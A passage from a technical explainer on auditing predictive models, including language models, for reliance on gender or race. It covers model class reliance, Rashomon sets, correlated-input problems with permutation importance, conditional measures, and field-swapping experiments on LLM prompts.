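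Missing inputs are a more serious problem. Suppose a secret score is 1 or 0 depending on a yes-or-no questionnaire answer that the public data omit. In one racial group 60% answer yes, and in another group of the same size 40% do. If race is the only recorded input, the best imitation predicts 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. Its loss is 0.24, which rises to 0.26 when the auditor switches race, so its MR is 1.08. With a 10% margin, the MCR is [1.00, 1.19]. An auditor might conclude that race plays a modest role, although the score depends entirely on a proxy for race.

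No imitation in this class relies on race as much as the secret model relies on the answer. The secret model reproduces its own scores exactly, so its e_orig is zero and its MR on the answer is infinite. COMPAS has the same problem if it always gives the same score to the same inputs. The range of 1.00 to 1.56 is therefore better read more narrowly, as a bound on how much race and sex can contribute to an accurate prediction of COMPAS scores from the five recorded inputs. That is evidence against a simple rule that adds points for race, but much weaker evidence about unrecorded proxies.

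Proxies recorded in the data are a separate problem. Fisher and colleagues treat prior offences as an admissible input but acknowledge that unequal arrest rates can make a criminal record a proxy for race. If race affects the score through prior offences, the effect appears in the second row of the table, not the first.

### Later methods for exploring the set

MCR covers one variable or group of variables at a time, so it doesn't show what else changes when a model relies less on race. Dong and Rudin record the MR of every variable for each model in the Rashomon set, and call the result a variable importance cloud. They studied 7,214 Broward County defendants, but predicted whether each person reoffended within two years rather than the COMPAS score. Some accurate logistic regression models did not rely on race at all. The highest MR was about 1.05 for race and 1.13 for prior criminal history.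 At the edge of the set, models that relied less on criminal history had to rely more on race to stay equally accurate. A company that reduces its model's reliance on one suspect input should therefore measure the others again.

Dong and Rudin approximated the set of logistic regressions by sampling. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, found every member of the set for decision trees with few leaves. Even with ten yes-or-no inputs, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees of depth four or less, far too many to score individually. Their program, TreeFARMS, builds trees branch by branch and abandons a partial tree once its loss would exceed the cutoff even if the unfinished branches classified every case perfectly. The auditor can then calculate the MR of each remaining tree, and the lowest and highest values give the exact MCR.

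Xin and colleagues used the complete set to check how much of it other methods find, and concluded that those methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of it. On one benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees. Other common methods found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were not accurate enough to belong to the set.

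Even an exact range for one dataset may change substantially when the data are resampled. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 cases 500 times. The Rashomon set contained between ten and more than 10,000 models, depending on the resample. For one variable, on a scale where 0 means no reliance, the range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range includes 0, which suggests that a model can predict well without relying on the variable, while the second suggests that every good model relies on it.

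Donnelly and colleagues propose reporting a distribution instead of a range. For each level of reliance k, they calculate the share of good models whose reliance is at most k, and average this share over the resampled datasets. The distribution is more stable than the range because no single model determines it, but this also makes it less suitable for some audits. A company could be using the one good model in a thousand that relies heavily on gender, and the distribution would hardly show that reliance.

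The range also changes with the type of model. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) builds sets that combine model types including decision trees, boosted trees, support vector machines and neural networks. The researchers considered 8,000 settings for each learning method and defined the set as all models within 5% of the best loss. On a version of the COMPAS data, they compared their mixed set with the sparse trees from TreeFARMS, scaling reliance so that each model's most important input scored 1. For one indicator of prior offences, most of the sparse trees scored near 0 or near 1, while many models in the mixed set scored between 0.25 and 0.6. An MCR for a single class can therefore misrepresent how much accurate models in general rely on an input.

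### What carries over to language models

Fisher and colleagues left open how to compute MCR for neural networks, which include language models. Their method requires minimizing a loss over the whole class of models, and training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find that minimum.

Later work on neural networks mostly collects examples of good models instead of bounding the whole set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the exact set as generally intractable for a neural network. It instead trains the same architecture repeatedly with different sources of randomness and examines how much the good networks differ in the inputs they rely on. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes an option that takes less compute, which is to switch off random parts of a trained network and treat each version as another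 model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) applies the Rashomon idea with large language models, but to sets of explanations that lead to good predictions, not to ranges of reliance.

Dong and Rudin made the problem manageable by holding most of a network fixed. They used a pretrained image network to convert 1,572 pictures of cats and dogs into 512 numbers each, and studied only the logistic regressions that classify a picture from those numbers. Their best regression was 74% accurate, compared with 75% for a small neural network trained on the same numbers. They sampled 417 good regressions. An auditor could try the same with a language model's internal representation of a biography. But none of the numbers would be a gender column, so the audit would give a range of reliance on each number, not on gender. The audit would also leave out models that represent the biography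 differently.

Two other substitutes are more practical for a hiring audit. In the first, which repeats the COMPAS analysis, the auditor puts the applicants' details in a table, fits a linear or kernel class to the language model's scores for them, and calculates the MCR of that class. The second uses a finite set of actual language models, which the auditor produces by fine-tuning one model several times or by writing several prompts for it. The auditor then keeps the versions that predict the true outcomes to within the margin and measures the MR of each.

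The simple class requires only a log of past scores, which may be all that a vendor will release, and it gives bounds that hold for every accurate model in the class. But it needs the same assumption as the COMPAS analysis, which is harder to defend for prose because a biography conveys gender through many details that a table would omit, like the questionnaire answer in the earlier example. Poor accuracy in the imitations is a warning sign. If they explain little of the variation in the language model's scores, their e_orig is large, and MR will stay near 1 even if the language model relies heavily on gender.

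An auditor who can query the language model can do better by switching the gender information and measuring the effect directly. If the vendor allows only a few queries, the auditor can use them to test the simple class. If switching gender changes the language model's scores a lot but barely changes an imitation's, the imitation is a poor guide to the language model's reliance on gender.

The finite collection avoids the need for imitations but shows only part of the range. Fisher and colleagues point out that the MR of any model in the Rashomon set is an upper bound on MCR− and a lower bound on MCR+. Suppose 20 fine-tuned models are accurate enough and have MRs from 1.02 to 1.30. Apart from sampling error, this shows that an accurate model can have an MR as low as 1.02, which is useful because the company could adopt that model. It also shows that an accurate model can have an MR of 1.30,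 but it doesn't rule out one with an MR of 2.

A small collection of models can easily miss one with high model reliance (MR). If 1% of the models that predict well have an MR above 2, then 20 drawn at random will include none of them 82% of the time. Fine-tuned versions of one model are not random draws. They start from the same weights and often use the same data and training method, so they are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble other models that predict well.

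Some evidence supports using small collections of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared small sets of models with about 2 million enumerated trees. The small sets gave close estimates of how much good models disagree in their predictions for the same people, as long as the models varied in both training data and parameters. This is a good reason to vary the data between fine-tuning runs, but disagreement in predictions does not measure the highest and lowest reliance. Xin and colleagues did test these extremes and found that 25% of the samples were usually enough to recover the MCR. However, they sampled evenly from a set they had already enumerated, and no one can enumerate such a set for a language model.

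Searching for the models with the lowest and highest reliance should work better than hoping to come across them. Fisher and colleagues suggest heuristic searches for classes where exact optimisation is too hard. For the lower end, an auditor could apply their weighted sum by fine-tuning a model on the real records together with copies that have another applicant's gender but the original outcome. For the upper end, an auditor could search over prompts. Tripathy and Buckmann's automated search for a biasing instruction found one that an auditor trying a handful of ordinary prompts would probably have missed. To count towards MCR, a model given such a prompt must also predict the true outcomes to within the margin.

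The model with the highest estimated MR in a search may simply be the one with the largest estimation error, and this becomes more likely as the auditor tries more models. The auditor should therefore remeasure the loss and MR of the most extreme models on records that were not used in the search.

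## What goes wrong when inputs are correlated

Switching gender between applicants creates records that combine one person's gender with another person's career. These records look realistic if gender has little to do with the other inputs, but if it is strongly correlated with them, many of the records describe people who are rare or could not exist. For example, if an auditor shuffles the sex column in a hospital's records, some pregnant patients become male.

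A model trained on those records has no examples of pregnant men to learn from. Its prediction for a pregnant man is an extrapolation, which depends on how its formula continues beyond the data. Any error in that prediction raises e_switch and therefore MR. MR then reflects both the model's reliance on sex and its behaviour on cases it will never be given.

### How extrapolation inflates importance

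Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, measured the effect in a simulation where they knew how much each input affected the outcome. In each of 50 runs, they generated 2,000 observations of ten inputs. Inputs 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, and the rest were independent. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. Inputs 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, input 6 had a weight of 0, and inputs 7 to 10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5.

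Inputs 1 to 5 have the same weight, so shuffling any one of them should reduce performance by the same amount. It did for linear models, but in random forests and neural networks, inputs 1 and 2 had higher importance scores than inputs 3, 4 and 5.

A linear model avoids the problem with correlated inputs because it applies the same weight everywhere, including where it has no data. With squared-error loss, shuffling an input x with weight w raises the loss of a fitted linear model by about 2 × w² × Var(x). The formula does not include the correlation between x and the other inputs.

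Random forests go wrong because correlated inputs can substitute for each other during training. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended only on input 1, but input 2 was strongly correlated with input 1, so some trees split the data on input 2 with little loss of accuracy. After a shuffle, a case might have a low value of input 1 and a high value of input 2, a combination absent from the training data. Each tree still predicts from the group the case falls into, and because some trees formed their groups using input 2, the forest's prediction changes with input 2 even though the outcome does not.

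For neural networks, the problem is unstable predictions. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 small networks on correlated data and found that the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. This variation adds to the loss on shuffled cases, which makes the shuffled input look important.

The result for neural networks doesn't always hold. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-input simulation. The random forest again overrated the correlated pair. The neural network, which explained about 99% of the variation in new data, gave the pair roughly the same importance as when all the inputs were independent.

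Linear models aren't always safe either. Borgonovo and colleagues also predicted Boston house prices with a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs. It explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. Shuffling one input, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so the shuffled predictions were much worse than predicting the average price for every house. Large terms that cancel out on real records probably stopped cancelling when one input changed alone.

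One way to detect bad extrapolation is to compare the model's predictions before and after the switch, as Borgonovo and colleagues do. If the predictions after the switch spread far outside the original range, the model is extrapolating badly. The check is less useful when a language model's score is a probability, because the score stays between 0 and 1 even for very strange inputs.

In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) developed a formal test for random forests. They measure how far each shuffled case is from the training cases the forest uses to predict it, and compare this with the distance after shuffling a column of random numbers added to the data before training. In a simulation with eight inputs, the p-values for two correlated inputs were no higher than 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent inputs were well above 0.5. The test becomes unreliable with many inputs because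 all the distances start to look alike. Foote and Krizanc already saw this in data with no more than 250 inputs.

### A proxy that duplicates gender

Extrapolation is not the only difficulty. When two inputs carry the same information, it is also unclear what "the model's reliance on gender" should mean, as an extreme example shows. Suppose half the applicants have G = 1 and half have G = 0, and the file contains a proxy P that always equals G. The outcome is y = G plus noise with a variance of 0.1. The model is

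f = aG + (1 − a)P,

where a is the share of the weight that falls on the gender column. On real records G and P are equal, so f = G for every a. All these models make the same predictions and have the same loss, e_orig = 0.1.

They differ once the auditor switches gender. Two random applicants have different values of G half the time, and when they do, the switch moves the prediction by a. So e_switch = 0.1 + 0.5a², and the MR of gender is 1 + 5a². The table also gives the MR of P, the MR of both columns when they move together, and conditional model reliance (CMR), which switches values only between applicants who match on the other inputs.

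| Weight on gender (a) | MR of G | MR of P | CMR of G | MR of G and P together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The MR of G measures how much a model's accuracy depends on the entry in the gender column, so it differs between models whose predictions agree on every real applicant. CMR measures how much accuracy the model gets from gender that the other inputs could not supply. Here that amount is zero, because applicants with the same P also have the same G, so switching their genders changes nothing. Permuting both columns together measures how much the model's accuracy depends on gender information from either column, which is the same for all three models.

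A company could remove the gender column and train a model with a = 0. The model's MR and CMR on gender would both be 1, and only the joint switch would reveal that its predictions are exactly those of a model that used gender directly.

If the model class contains every a from 0 to 1, its model class reliance is [1, 6], whatever the margin, because all the models are equally accurate. Without that limit on a, the range has no upper bound. A model with weights of 10 on G and −9 on P also predicts real records perfectly apart from the noise, so no real record could rule it out, but its MR is 501. For a switched record with G = 1 and P = 0, it predicts 10, although outcomes average 0 or 1.

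The value of a may also depend on training details unrelated to discrimination. A common way to train linear models penalises the sum of the squared weights, which here gives a = 0.5. With ten identical gender columns, the same penalty would give each a weight of 0.1. Each column would then have an MR of only 1.05, while the MR of all ten together would still be 6. A biography can also convey gender through many words at once, so switching only one of them can likewise understate the model's reliance on gender.

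### Defining and estimating conditional model reliance

Fisher and colleagues introduced CMR for cases like this one. They give the example of a model that predicts promotions from age and wealth, which are correlated. An analyst may want to know how much the model relies on information that only the wealth data supply. With G for gender and X for the other inputs, the expected loss after a conditional switch is

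e_cond = E[L(f(G_a, X_b), Y_b) given that X_a = X_b],

averaged over the values of X in the population. CMR is e_cond / e_orig. If gender is independent of the other inputs, CMR equals MR. Because each applicant receives a gender that occurs among people with the same record, a conditional switch never creates an impossible combination.

Exact matches may be rare, so Fisher and colleagues offer three ways to estimate CMR. We can illustrate them with the earlier pool of 100 applicants, in which 10 women and 30 men have long experience and 40 women and 20 men do not.

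Matching switches gender only between applicants in the same experience group. The estimator has to correct for group size, because larger groups form disproportionately many pairs. The 40 experienced applicants are 40% of the pool but form only 31% of the matched pairs, so each of their pairs needs more weight. Matching works when the other inputs have few possible values and matches are common, but it fails for a file with exact salaries and dates, where hardly any two records agree.

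**Weighting** uses all pairs but gives each new combination a weight of P(gender given the other inputs) / P(gender). Women make up 25% of experienced applicants and 50% of the pool, so an experienced applicant's record gets a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 when "woman" is put on it and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 when "man" is. An impossible combination gets a weight of zero. The auditor has to know these probabilities or estimate them well.

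**Switching residuals** suits numerical inputs. To measure reliance on salary, the auditor predicts each applicant's salary from the other inputs and switches only the differences between actual and predicted salary among applicants. If one applicant earns $3,000 more than predicted, another is given their own predicted salary plus $3,000. The auditor doesn't need matches, but must assume that these differences follow the same distribution whatever the other inputs are. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) calls this kind of assumption restrictive in general, though it holds when the inputs jointly follow a normal distribution.

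Gender violates that assumption. If women are coded as 1 and men as 0, the predicted value is 0.25 for experienced applicants and 0.67 for the others. An experienced woman therefore has a residual of 0.75, and adding it to the prediction for an inexperienced applicant gives a gender of 1.42, which is not a valid value.

For an attribute with two values, two predictions per applicant are enough, as with MR. The auditor weights the two losses by the probabilities that someone with that record is a woman or a man, and so needs a classifier that estimates them accurately.

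Hooker and colleagues argue that measuring variable importance always requires "one more model", such as that classifier. The extra model can predict the input from the other inputs, as here, or it can be a new predictor trained after dropping or shuffling the input. Hooker and colleagues show that the two approaches are closely related. For linear models, the expected rise in squared-error loss from conditional switching is about twice the rise from dropping the input and refitting. Like the rise from refitting, CMR can therefore be low because other inputs carry the same information, even if the model under audit never uses those inputs.

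### Repairs from 2026

Even conditional methods can produce unrealistic values. Borgonovo and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Switching residuals keeps most new points close to the real ones but puts some below 0 or above 1. Borgonovo and colleagues propose three ways to fix this.

The simplest adds a transformation to residual switching:

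1. Replace each value with its rank, then convert the ranks to values on a normal (bell-shaped) curve.
2. Predict the input of interest from the others on this new scale.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

Step 4 returns only values within the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the inputs. Each input may have any distribution, but the inputs must be jointly normal once each has been converted to a normal distribution.

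Their next repair replaces steps 2 and 3 with knockoffs, artificial inputs that imitate the correlations among the real ones. In the Boston data, the rise in loss from switching the zoning variable fell from about 220 to 54 with knockoffs and to 0.72 with shuffled residuals. Two methods with similar theoretical guarantees can therefore disagree widely on real data.

The third repair uses accumulated local effects (ALE), a method for plotting how predictions change with an input. It divides the input's range into short intervals and moves each case only from one end of its interval to the other, so the new records stay close to real ones. Borgonovo and colleagues built two indices from these small changes. In the ten-input simulation, one index still ranked the inputs wrongly, and the other gave the correlated pair the same importance as inputs 3 to 5.

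None of these repairs suits a gender column well. A column with two values has no meaningful ranking to convert to a normal curve, and its values can't be changed by a small amount. The repairs are more useful for numerical proxies such as salary or length of career breaks.

### Whether conditional measures understate reliance

Borgonovo and colleagues treat the conditional result as the correct one. By that standard, the correct rise in loss for inputs 1 and 2 in the ten-input simulation is 0.167 when they are independent but only 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9, even though the formula that generated the outcome gives both inputs a weight of 1 in either case.

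Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, regard it as an error that an input's conditional importance falls as its correlation with another input rises. In their example, a linear model has inputs with variance 1, and input 1 has weight β and correlation ρ with input 2. The limiting conditional importance of input 1 is β²(1 − ρ²), which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. An independent input with a tiny weight could then appear more important than either correlated input. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the same effect and suggest a correction, but it is exact only for linear models.

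Correlation between inputs is a serious problem for a discrimination audit. Suppose the outcome is gender plus noise, and the model predicts from gender alone, so f = G. The data also include a proxy for gender that the model ignores. As the proxy becomes a better copy of gender, model reliance (MR) stays the same but conditional model reliance (CMR) falls, even though the model has not changed.

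| Applicants whose proxy matches their gender | MR of gender | CMR of gender |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 6 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 |

The model is the same in every row, and its decisions depend entirely on gender. A company could lower its CMR just by adding a redundant column to the file.

Zhu and Apley use local effects differently. They accumulate the effects of small changes in an input along paths that stay close to the data, and define the input's importance as the variance of the accumulated effects. If the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, an input's importance is the variance of its term, however correlated the inputs are. In their tests, the measure ranked inputs much as ordinary permutation did when the model extrapolated well, and more reliably when it did not. But if a proxy exactly duplicates gender, no path can change one without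 changing the other, so even this method has to move away from the data to separate them.

### Explaining the model or respecting the data

The disagreement over correlated inputs is older than these repairs, and much of it concerns Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. To calculate them, an analyst must decide how to fill in the inputs treated as unknown. Marginal methods draw values without regard to the known inputs, while conditional methods draw only values that are likely given the known inputs.

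*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal methods on causal grounds. It distinguishes a person's true characteristics from the algorithm's inputs. Gender may influence a person's career, but only the inputs cause the algorithm's output. An analyst can therefore change one input and leave the rest alone, whatever causal links exist outside the algorithm. Drawing values conditionally would let the other inputs change too, so their effects would be counted as effects of the input under study.

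In a simple example, two inputs are always equal, each 0 or 1, and a model returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the prediction is 1, which is 0.5 above the average prediction. Conditional Shapley values divide this 0.5 equally between the inputs, so the ignored input gets half the credit. Marginal Shapley values give the full 0.5 to the first input.

CMR errs in the opposite direction. It gives an input no credit for anything the other inputs can predict about it, whereas conditional Shapley values credit an input for helping to predict the others. If the file contained a duplicate of gender, a model that used only the original would have a CMR of 1 for gender, while conditional Shapley values would give the unused duplicate half the credit. Because measures called "conditional" can give such different results, an auditor has to check which one a software package calculates.

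The argument for testing a model only on realistic combinations of inputs is that its behaviour on impossible ones is largely accidental. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output at implausible combinations "holds little practical relevance". The duplicate example supports this. The model with an MR of 501 is harmless as long as gender and the proxy always agree, because it treats everyone exactly as the other models do.

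Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and used each method to rank the inputs for every applicant. They then set the top-ranked inputs to their average values, one at a time, up to ten. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional ranking. The conditional method sometimes assigned importance to inputs that the model ignored, and changing those inputs did not affect the applicant's predicted risk.

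The conditional ranking did better in an experiment on genes. Chen and colleagues simulated patients' drug responses from 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and checked which ranking recovered more of the 40. Spreading credit to genes that the model had not picked helped because the aim was to learn about biology.

A discrimination audit resembles the loan example because both concern what a particular model does. But Chen and colleagues think conditional values can also help detect bias. They trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, and the conditional values assigned some importance to body mass index even though it was not an input. They suggest the same method could reveal indirect dependence on an excluded attribute such as gender, though they note that a simple correlation analysis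 could also find proxies.

This method does not separate proxies from qualifications. If an employer hires on experience alone and men have more of it, the method would credit gender because gender helps predict experience. That may be worth knowing, but a gap between group averages already provides nearly the same information.

### Choosing what to switch in an audit

Marginal switching is the better starting point for a protected attribute with strong proxies. It can detect a model that uses gender directly even when other inputs carry the same information. It also tests how the model treats people with unusual records. Women with typically male careers are rare in some occupations, but the audit should still detect whether the model marks them down for being women. Conditional switching gives such cases little weight because they are rare.

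Datta, Sen and Zick chose marginal switching for a similar reason. In their moving-company example, breaking the correlation between gender and lifting ability lets the auditor test each separately.

An analyst who favours conditioning may still end up with marginal switching when the input under study is gender. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the analyst might condition only on inputs believed to affect the one under study. Gender may affect a person's occupation, salary and career breaks, but none of these affects gender. For a typical job application this leaves nothing to condition on, so CMR becomes ordinary MR.

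An auditor can exclude permutations that produce impossible records, such as a pregnant man, while keeping those that produce merely rare ones. A pregnant patient's record then keeps its original sex entry, so it can't be used to measure the model's reliance on sex. The auditor should report how many records this affects, because the audit's result doesn't apply to those patients.

Switching gender alone also fails to detect a model that uses only proxies for gender. Friedler (2023), in a presentation on auditing algorithms, separates direct from indirect influence. An auditor tests direct influence by replacing the attribute with random noise, and indirect influence by also removing information about the attribute from the other inputs. A practical way to test indirect influence is to move gender and its proxies together from one applicant to another. This also reduces extrapolation, because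 the moved values all come from one real person.

Inputs left out of the group can still conflict with the permuted ones. For example, permuting gender and hair length together could still label a member of a women's sports club as male. Fisher and colleagues mention adding every input that predicts the attribute to the group. If the remaining inputs are then independent of the group, the marginal and conditional versions give the same result.

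But a larger group is also harder to interpret. If the moving company's model uses lifting ability and ignores gender, switching gender alone gives an MR of 1. Switching gender and lifting ability together gives a higher MR, which could be mistaken for discrimination even though the model is only selecting for strength. The auditor can avoid this mistake by measuring several groups: gender alone, then gender with proxies that have no bearing on the job, such as hair length, then a group that adds disputed inputs such as experience. If MR rises sharply at the last step, the conclusion depends on whether experience is a legitimate criterion, which the auditor can't determine from the statistics.

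The auditor must measure each group of inputs directly, because the results for single inputs don't add up to the result for the group. In the duplicate example with a = 0.5, switching either column alone raises the loss by 125%, but switching both raises it by 500%. Hooker and colleagues likewise find that no measure of single inputs can recover the joint importance of a correlated pair.

CMR is still useful for testing a company's claim that it needs the gender column. A CMR close to 1 means that the model gets almost no accuracy from gender beyond what the other inputs could supply, which weakens the claim. But a CMR close to 1 should not count as evidence that the model doesn't use gender.

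## Swapping fields in a structured prompt

Many prompts that companies send to language models are forms. Software takes one row of a database, writes each column as a named field, such as "gender: female" or "experience: 7 years", and adds a question at the end. Gender still has its own field, so an auditor can swap its values between records as in a table, and the definitions of model reliance and prediction change apply unchanged. The main difference is that a language model's answer also depends on the field names, the layout and the wording of the question.

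### The procedure

1. Fix the template, including the instructions, the field names, the order of the fields and the answer options.
2. Submit each record as it stands and save the probability of each answer.
3. Replace one field's value with the value from another record, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Fields that carry the same information, such as gender and title (Mr or Mrs), should move together.
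4. Submit the altered prompt and save the probabilities again. If the prompt asks for a choice between two people, submit it with each person first in turn and average the results.
5. For MR, divide the average loss on the altered prompts by the average loss on the originals. For prediction change, compare the probabilities themselves.

*VRLLM* (2026) applies this kind of swap to a language model that classifies transactions. Replacing a product code with one that had a higher rate of positive cases in the training data raised the predicted probability, and the reverse swap lowered it. The researchers warn that a swap can break the correlations among fields. The result therefore shows how sensitive the model is to the entry, not what would have happened if the transaction itself had been different.

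Step 3 treats each field as a single unit. A language model may split "Age: 50" into several tokens. *TabSHAP* (2026), which measures importance by removing fields, treats these tokens as one block because deleting single tokens can corrupt the prompt's syntax. The model might then react to the corrupted syntax rather than to the missing age.

Positive and negative changes can cancel in step 5. If a model adds 10 points for women, switching a man's entry to "female" raises his score by 10 and switching a woman's entry to "male" lowers hers by 10, so the average change in a balanced sample is zero. The auditor can avoid this by subtracting the score with "male" from the score with "female" for every record, or by averaging the absolute values of the changes.

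Step 4 averages over presentation order because models often favour one position. Wu and Xiao found that, when choosing between two patients, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the one listed first and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the one listed second. In one set of tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave different answers in the two orders for 41% of the unaltered pairs. The order of the answer options matters too. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) found that the order in which a sample answer listed the possible actions had an average effect of 18.5 points.

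Auditors can also write the records themselves. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) generates freelancer profiles with every combination of the chosen attributes to break the correlations found in real data. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) does the same for credit, hiring and rental applications. Its prompts describe the applicant as a man or a woman and vary race, age, citizenship and education in the same sentence. Across 18 models, women scored higher than men on a 100-point scale, by 0.37 points in hiring, 0.53 in credit and 0.72 in rental housing.

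These effects are small, but the hiring profiles left little room for larger ones. Every applicant had eight years of relevant experience, all the essential skills and three years of strong ratings. The average score was 94.7, and 14% of the scores were exactly 100. A model that uses gender to decide between borderline applicants could show almost no effect on applicants this strong. An audit should therefore include records near the decision threshold. Swapping fields between real applicants will usually provide some.

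### What the calls cost

A regression can score a million altered records in seconds, but each altered prompt requires a separate call to the language model. With 200 records, the all-pairs estimator from Fisher and colleagues takes 200 × 199 = 39,800 calls on top of the 200 for the original records. The split-half estimator takes only 200 extra calls.

For a field with two values, such as gender, 200 extra calls are also enough for the exact all-pairs estimate. A field with four categories needs at most 600. The estimate needs the full 39,800 only when every record has a different value, as with exact salaries. In that case, the auditor can use the split-half estimator or a random sample of pairs instead. Prompts that compare two people need twice as many calls, because the auditor must present the people in both orders, and repeated runs multiply the total again.

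Methods that divide credit among all the fields require many more model calls. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) calculates Shapley values for language models that classify financial records. For each record, this takes roughly two calls per field for every random ordering, so 200 records with 20 fields would need about 8,000 calls for a single ordering. If the audit concerns only gender, most of those calls are unnecessary.

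### An experiment with proxies of known value

The hardest part of an audit is judging how much reliance on a proxy is reasonable. Wu and Xiao built a task where this amount is known, and ran it in August 2026 on the three models above and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max. Each prompt describes two simulated patients and asks which one to treat first. In the main version, each patient has twelve numeric fields with clinical names. Eight help determine the patient's true risk, and the other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one of two groups that the prompt never mentions. The prompt also lists eighty earlier patients with their risk scores, so that the model can infer which fields matter.

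For each of 99 pairs, Wu and Xiao took the patient with the higher true risk and gave that patient the proxy values they would have had in each group, leaving everything else the same. Reliance is the resulting difference in choice probability:

reliance = P(chosen, with proxies as in group 1) − P(chosen, with proxies as in group 0),

averaged over pairs and presentation orders. This is prediction change with a direction, and it takes 99 × 2 × 2 = 396 calls per model and condition.

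They made the same change for two references. One is the rule that generated the risk scores, which shows how much the choice should change for someone who knows that rule. The other is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same eighty examples in the prompt, which shows what a simple statistical method can learn from them. The table gives reliance in percentage points as the proxies' contribution to true risk rises from zero to about a third of its variance.

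| | Worthless proxies | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 6 | 17 | 27 |
| Regression on the same examples | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

When the proxies were worthless, the models still moved by 21 to 29 points. As the proxies became informative, the regression's reliance rose by 23 points, while the models' reliance hardly changed. Wu and Xiao fitted a line to each model's reliance against the regression's, where a slope of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. The slope was 0.05 (90% interval −0.04 to 0.13) when pooled over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen and two sets of field names. They left GPT out of this figure because its answers vary between runs. When they measured GPT twice more and averaged the results,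 its slope was 0.28, still far from 1.

Much of the unwarranted reliance may come from a general failure to learn the rule. With worthless proxies, the regression ranked 2% of the pairs wrongly, while the models ranked 30% to 38% wrongly. A model that can't tell which fields matter may treat every high number as a bad sign, including those in the proxy fields. Two other results fit this explanation. When the prompt stated the weight of each field, Sonnet made almost no errors and its reliance on the proxies was exactly zero. With six fields instead of twelve, GPT ranked only 9% of pairs wrongly and its reliance fell to 7 points.

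Even so, accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring reliance. With two sets of examples in the six-field task, Sonnet's error rates were 27% and 26%, but its reliance was +10 points with one set and −8 with the other.

### Display format and field names

To test whether the models treated high numbers as a sign of need, Wu and Xiao divided each worthless proxy into four bands, labeled either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contain the same information, and the regression's reliance was −5 points for both.

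| Model | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on a field when its levels were ordered, although the interval for DeepSeek includes zero. A model can therefore favour one group simply because the group's numbers tend to be higher, even without any association between that group and need. A gender field has no order, but many proxies for gender do, such as salary bands or years of unbroken employment. An auditor can easily test for this by replacing an ordered field's values with arbitrary codes and repeating the swap.

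Field names had a large effect when the prompt contained no examples. Wu and Xiao renamed the worthless proxies from biomarkers to social characteristics such as "community_health_index", without changing their values. Reliance fell by 21 points for Sonnet, 15 for GPT, 9 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. The drop could reflect learned caution about social characteristics, but some of it probably comes from the meaning of the words, since a high community health index suggests less need. But with eighty examples in the prompt, Sonnet's reliance on the socially named proxies rose from −1 to 19 points, nearly as high as with the biomarker names.

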